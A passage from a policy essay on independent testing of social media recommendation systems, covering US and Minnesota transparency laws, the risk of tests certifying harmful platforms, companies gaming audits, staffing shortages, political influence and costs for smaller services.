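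In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would open platform data to approved researchers but has not become law. Minnesota passed its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act in 2024, and it took effect in July 2025. The law requires platforms to explain how their ranking weighs users' own judgements of quality against other signals, and to publish the results of experiments on 1,000 or more users. It requires more public disclosure about A/B tests than the *Digital Services Act* does, but companies still report on themselves.

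American courts can also change a platform's design. In August 2026, Meta agreed to default time limits for teenagers and restrictions on late-night use as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement, subject to court approval. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Without usage data, outsiders could confirm that the limits exist but not that teenagers sleep more.

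### What could go wrong

Compulsory tests could give harmful platforms a certificate. In the earlier example, 90% of harmless platforms and 40% of harmful ones pass the test, so a pass lowers the chance that a platform is harmful from 50% to 31%. If 85% of harmful platforms passed, the chance would fall only to 49%, yet the company could still advertise the result. Testers should therefore show that their method can detect a problem, for instance by running it in simulation on an old ranking that the company withdrew as harmful. They should also certify only what they tested, because a specific finding such as "Exposure to self-harm videos was below 2% in this group" is harder to misuse than an overall verdict of "positive".

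Companies might also tune their systems to the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted, and a platform could give auditors a system that behaves better than the one its users have. The audit rules account for this by counting errors in the test environment as misstatements, and they also suggest data scraping and tests on the live service. Artificial accounts that the company does not know about would provide a further check.

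A company could also tune its system more subtly, by improving only the measures in the test. This is easier if the test plan is fixed in advance and the company can read it. Testers could instead publish a list of ten measures, pick three at random and share the selection only with the regulator until the test is over. If a company had improved only seven of the ten, there would be a 29% chance that all three came from those seven. The plan would still be fixed before the results were known, but the company would have to take all ten measures seriously.

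There may be too few suitable people to do this work. Testers need to understand machine learning, experiments and the harm in question, and must not have recently sold the company related advice. Large auditing firms told the Commission that even the first ordinary audits would be difficult to carry out to the required standard. The amount of labour is a smaller obstacle. If each test took the nine person-months that Mosnar and colleagues spent on repeating audits of TikTok, one test a year for all 28 designated services would need 21 full-time staff, though tests inside a company could take several times longer. The audit rules let several organisations share an audit, so a university could supply the skills that an accounting firm lacks. Regulators could also start with feeds that rank by predicted engagement and leave online shops until later.

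State influence over speech is harder to guard against. A government that appoints the testers and picks the measures could punish a platform for hosting the government's critics. Lubin and Gilbert try to avoid this by starting with mental health and trust, which they consider apolitical. It is doubtful that trust is apolitical, because people may become less trusting when they learn about real corruption, so a ranking that hid such news could score better. A safer rule would let a body outside government choose the measures, as Eder proposes, and make the regulator publish every instruction it gives to testers. Tests could still report effects on political speech, but a platform should not fail because one lawful opinion spread further than another.

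The cost of testing would be hardest on smaller firms. A €1 million test comes to about two cents per user for a service with 45 million users, and less than half a cent for one with 250 million. The *Digital Services Act* exempts services with fewer than 45 million users from these duties, but a company that crosses the line takes on all of them within months. Lubin and Gilbert's steps would reduce the burden, since a service with 45 million users would only have to collect data. The duty could also depend on what the service optimises for. A tester could confirm once that Wikipedia does not rank its articles to keep people scrolling, and return only if that changed.
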